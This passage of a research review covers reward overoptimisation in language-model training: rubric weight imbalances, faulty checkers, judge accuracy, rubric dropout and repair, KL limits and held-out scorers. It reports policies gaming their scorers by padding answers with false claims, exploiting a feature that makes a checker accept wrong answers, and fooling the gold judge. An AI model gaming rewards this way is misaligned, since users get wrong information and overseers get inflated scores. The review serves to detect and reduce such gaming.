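The likely cause is the imbalance described earlier, with 90.2% of the rubrics' weight on things to include and 8.6% on faults to avoid. If a longer answer meets an extra 10% of the "include" criteria by weight but fails an extra 20% of the "avoid" criteria, it gains 9.0 points and loses 1.7. Adding material can therefore raise the score even when some of it is wrong. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

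The comparison without a rubric was not neutral either, because the judges had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a reasonable way to judge medical advice, but it makes a preference for the original model more likely. The preference was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the panel favoured the original model on 57% of the prompts that had a clear majority.

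Each configuration ran only once, so another random seed might give different figures. The panel consists of models, not physicians. When medical and science experts marked criteria, the panel members matched them about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, and GPT-4o-mini did somewhat worse. The panel may therefore be mistaken about some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that it counts as wrong under the strong medical scorer.

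### When the type of reward matters

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what a model gains from each type of reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time with the same algorithm, changing only the prompts and the reward. For the web prompts, which are questions on many subjects, mostly scientific, a small answer matcher replaced the rule checker.

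| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Rule checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web | Answer matcher | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The type of reward made little difference to the maths score. Training on chat prompts with a reward model that used no reference answers raised it almost as much as checking maths answers did. The runs that scored 29.9 and 61.2 in chat differ in both prompts and reward, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the reward alone. Switching to the reward model added only 4.4 points to the chat score with maths prompts, but 12.7 with web prompts, where answers can vary in more ways that a reader cares about. No run used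 a checker on chat prompts, because they have no reference answers.

A model trained on a mixture of maths and chat prompts, with the reward model scoring all its answers, reached 78.6 on MATH-500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. Using the rule checker for the maths answers instead raised the MATH-500 score to 81.0 but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 46.5.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognise correct reasoning. Alternatively, Qwen may need very little guidance to improve at maths, as the experiment with random rewards suggests. Each run also had only 60 rounds of sampling, which may be too few to show the late declines that other studies found.

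### Why accuracy on fixed data predicts so little

Before training, developers usually choose a scorer by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that training with the more accurate scorer often produced the worse policy.

The task was story writing. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It then labelled other pairs, which were used to train two kinds of smaller judge. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and "answer-only" judges gave only the verdict. Each policy repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy.

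The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the policy trained with the answer-only judge. Peak ratings differed by 126 Elo points on average, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. More training could also make a thinking judge a worse source of rewards. A version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

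The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the results do not show that reasoning itself is harmful. The gold judge was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by answer-only judges won 42, too few to show a difference. A high rating also did not guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained by an answer-only judge had the same opening line.

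A judge's accuracy can mislead because a fixed test counts each mistake once, whereas the effect of a mistake in training depends on how often the policy gives that kind of answer, which changes as the policy learns. Accuracy still has some value. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, and those with 92% or more improved it.

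### Better scorers

Gupta and Joshi found that developers have tested most remedies for scorer errors against only one kind of error. The most common remedy is a better scorer. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak scorer and 0.95 with the strong one. In their science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Raychev and colleagues found that using a larger judge generally helped, even when the original judge was already larger than the policy.

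For maths, an option that takes less compute is the combination described earlier, in which a small model checks the answers that the rules reject. In one training study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and the time per step by 6%, but the study did not report how often the small model accepted wrong answers.

If an accurate scorer is too expensive to use all the time, a developer can use it on some steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to delay learning rather than let it plateau, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. Even then, the model usually kept producing the feature that made the faulty checker accept wrong answers. It had learned to combine that feature with correct working, so the faulty checker accepted everything and the model learned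 only from the perfect one.

### Rubrics that are harder to exploit

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, dropping the same criteria for every answer in a group so that the scores remained comparable. GPT-4o-mini scored the training answers, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored answers to separate test questions.

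Without dropout, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same test rose to 72%. The table shows each run's peak gold score and its average late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Medicine, late average | Medicine, peak | Science, late average | Science, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
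| No dropout | 28.2 | 31.2 | 50.4 | 67.5 |
| About 30% dropped | 29.2 | 30.9 | 56.8 | 69.4 |
| About 50% dropped | 30.1 | 31.5 | 57.4 | 69.8 |

Late in training, dropout added up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, and up to 3 points in medicine with a smaller model. It barely raised the peak scores and only slowed the decline that followed. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given 67.5, about 10 points more than continuing with dropout, so dropout is most useful when nobody can tell where the peak is. It needs no extra calls to the judge, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

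*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) revises the criteria during training. Once every answer in a group gets full marks on a criterion, that criterion no longer affects the advantages. *RARE* replaces some of these criteria with new ones based on differences between the current answers, and keeps the rest unchanged. The 4-billion-parameter policy learned to write video scripts.

With fixed rubrics, the model averaged 71.98. Replacing used-up criteria with checks for flaws in the current answers raised this to 75.80, while replacing them with descriptions of good qualities raised it to 73.96. The advantage of checking for flaws fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics give too little weight to faults. Averaging over four training seeds makes these figures more reliable than those from a single run, but GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the final answers, so some of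 the gain may reflect its own preferences. Two other methods of revising rubrics did worse than the corresponding fixed rubrics, so the way criteria change also matters.

Researchers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, had one model write bad answers that would get full marks under a rubric, and another repair the rubric so that those answers no longer would. In a simple example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that adds that Paris is in Asia still gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

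After up to seven rounds of repair, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy on fixed data may not carry over to training, but policies trained on the repaired rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 settings. The method misses any gaps that the attacking model does not find.

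### Limiting how far the policy moves

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues tried several strengths with an answer-only judge, and reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. A penalty strong enough for one judge may therefore be stronger than necessary for another.

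Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the distance should depend on the amount of preference data. They assume that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, then the expected gain in quality is at most

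σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2 × p × M)))

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of N normal draws is only about σ × √(2 × log N) above average, so each further improvement takes many more comparisons.

For example, if p is 0.01, then 3,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 4.1, and 300,000 support about 8.7. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit on the gain by only 45%. Allowing a larger divergence than the data support cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimisation.

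Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, so the formula is more useful for showing how the limit grows than for calculating its exact value.

### Keeping one scorer out of training

None of these methods determines when to stop training, and the training score is a poor guide because it usually keeps rising. A held-out scorer, which never provides rewards, can show when the answers start getting worse. The dropout experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out scorer. It cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it was affordable for a check every 20 steps but not for scoring every training answer.

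Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less compute and uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the model is to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. With the weak scorers, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The signal can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out, because the sampled answers are based on the same rubric.

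A held-out scorer can also have blind spots, especially if it resembles the training scorer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge as well, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. People reading a sample of those answers could have noticed a problem that neither score revealed.
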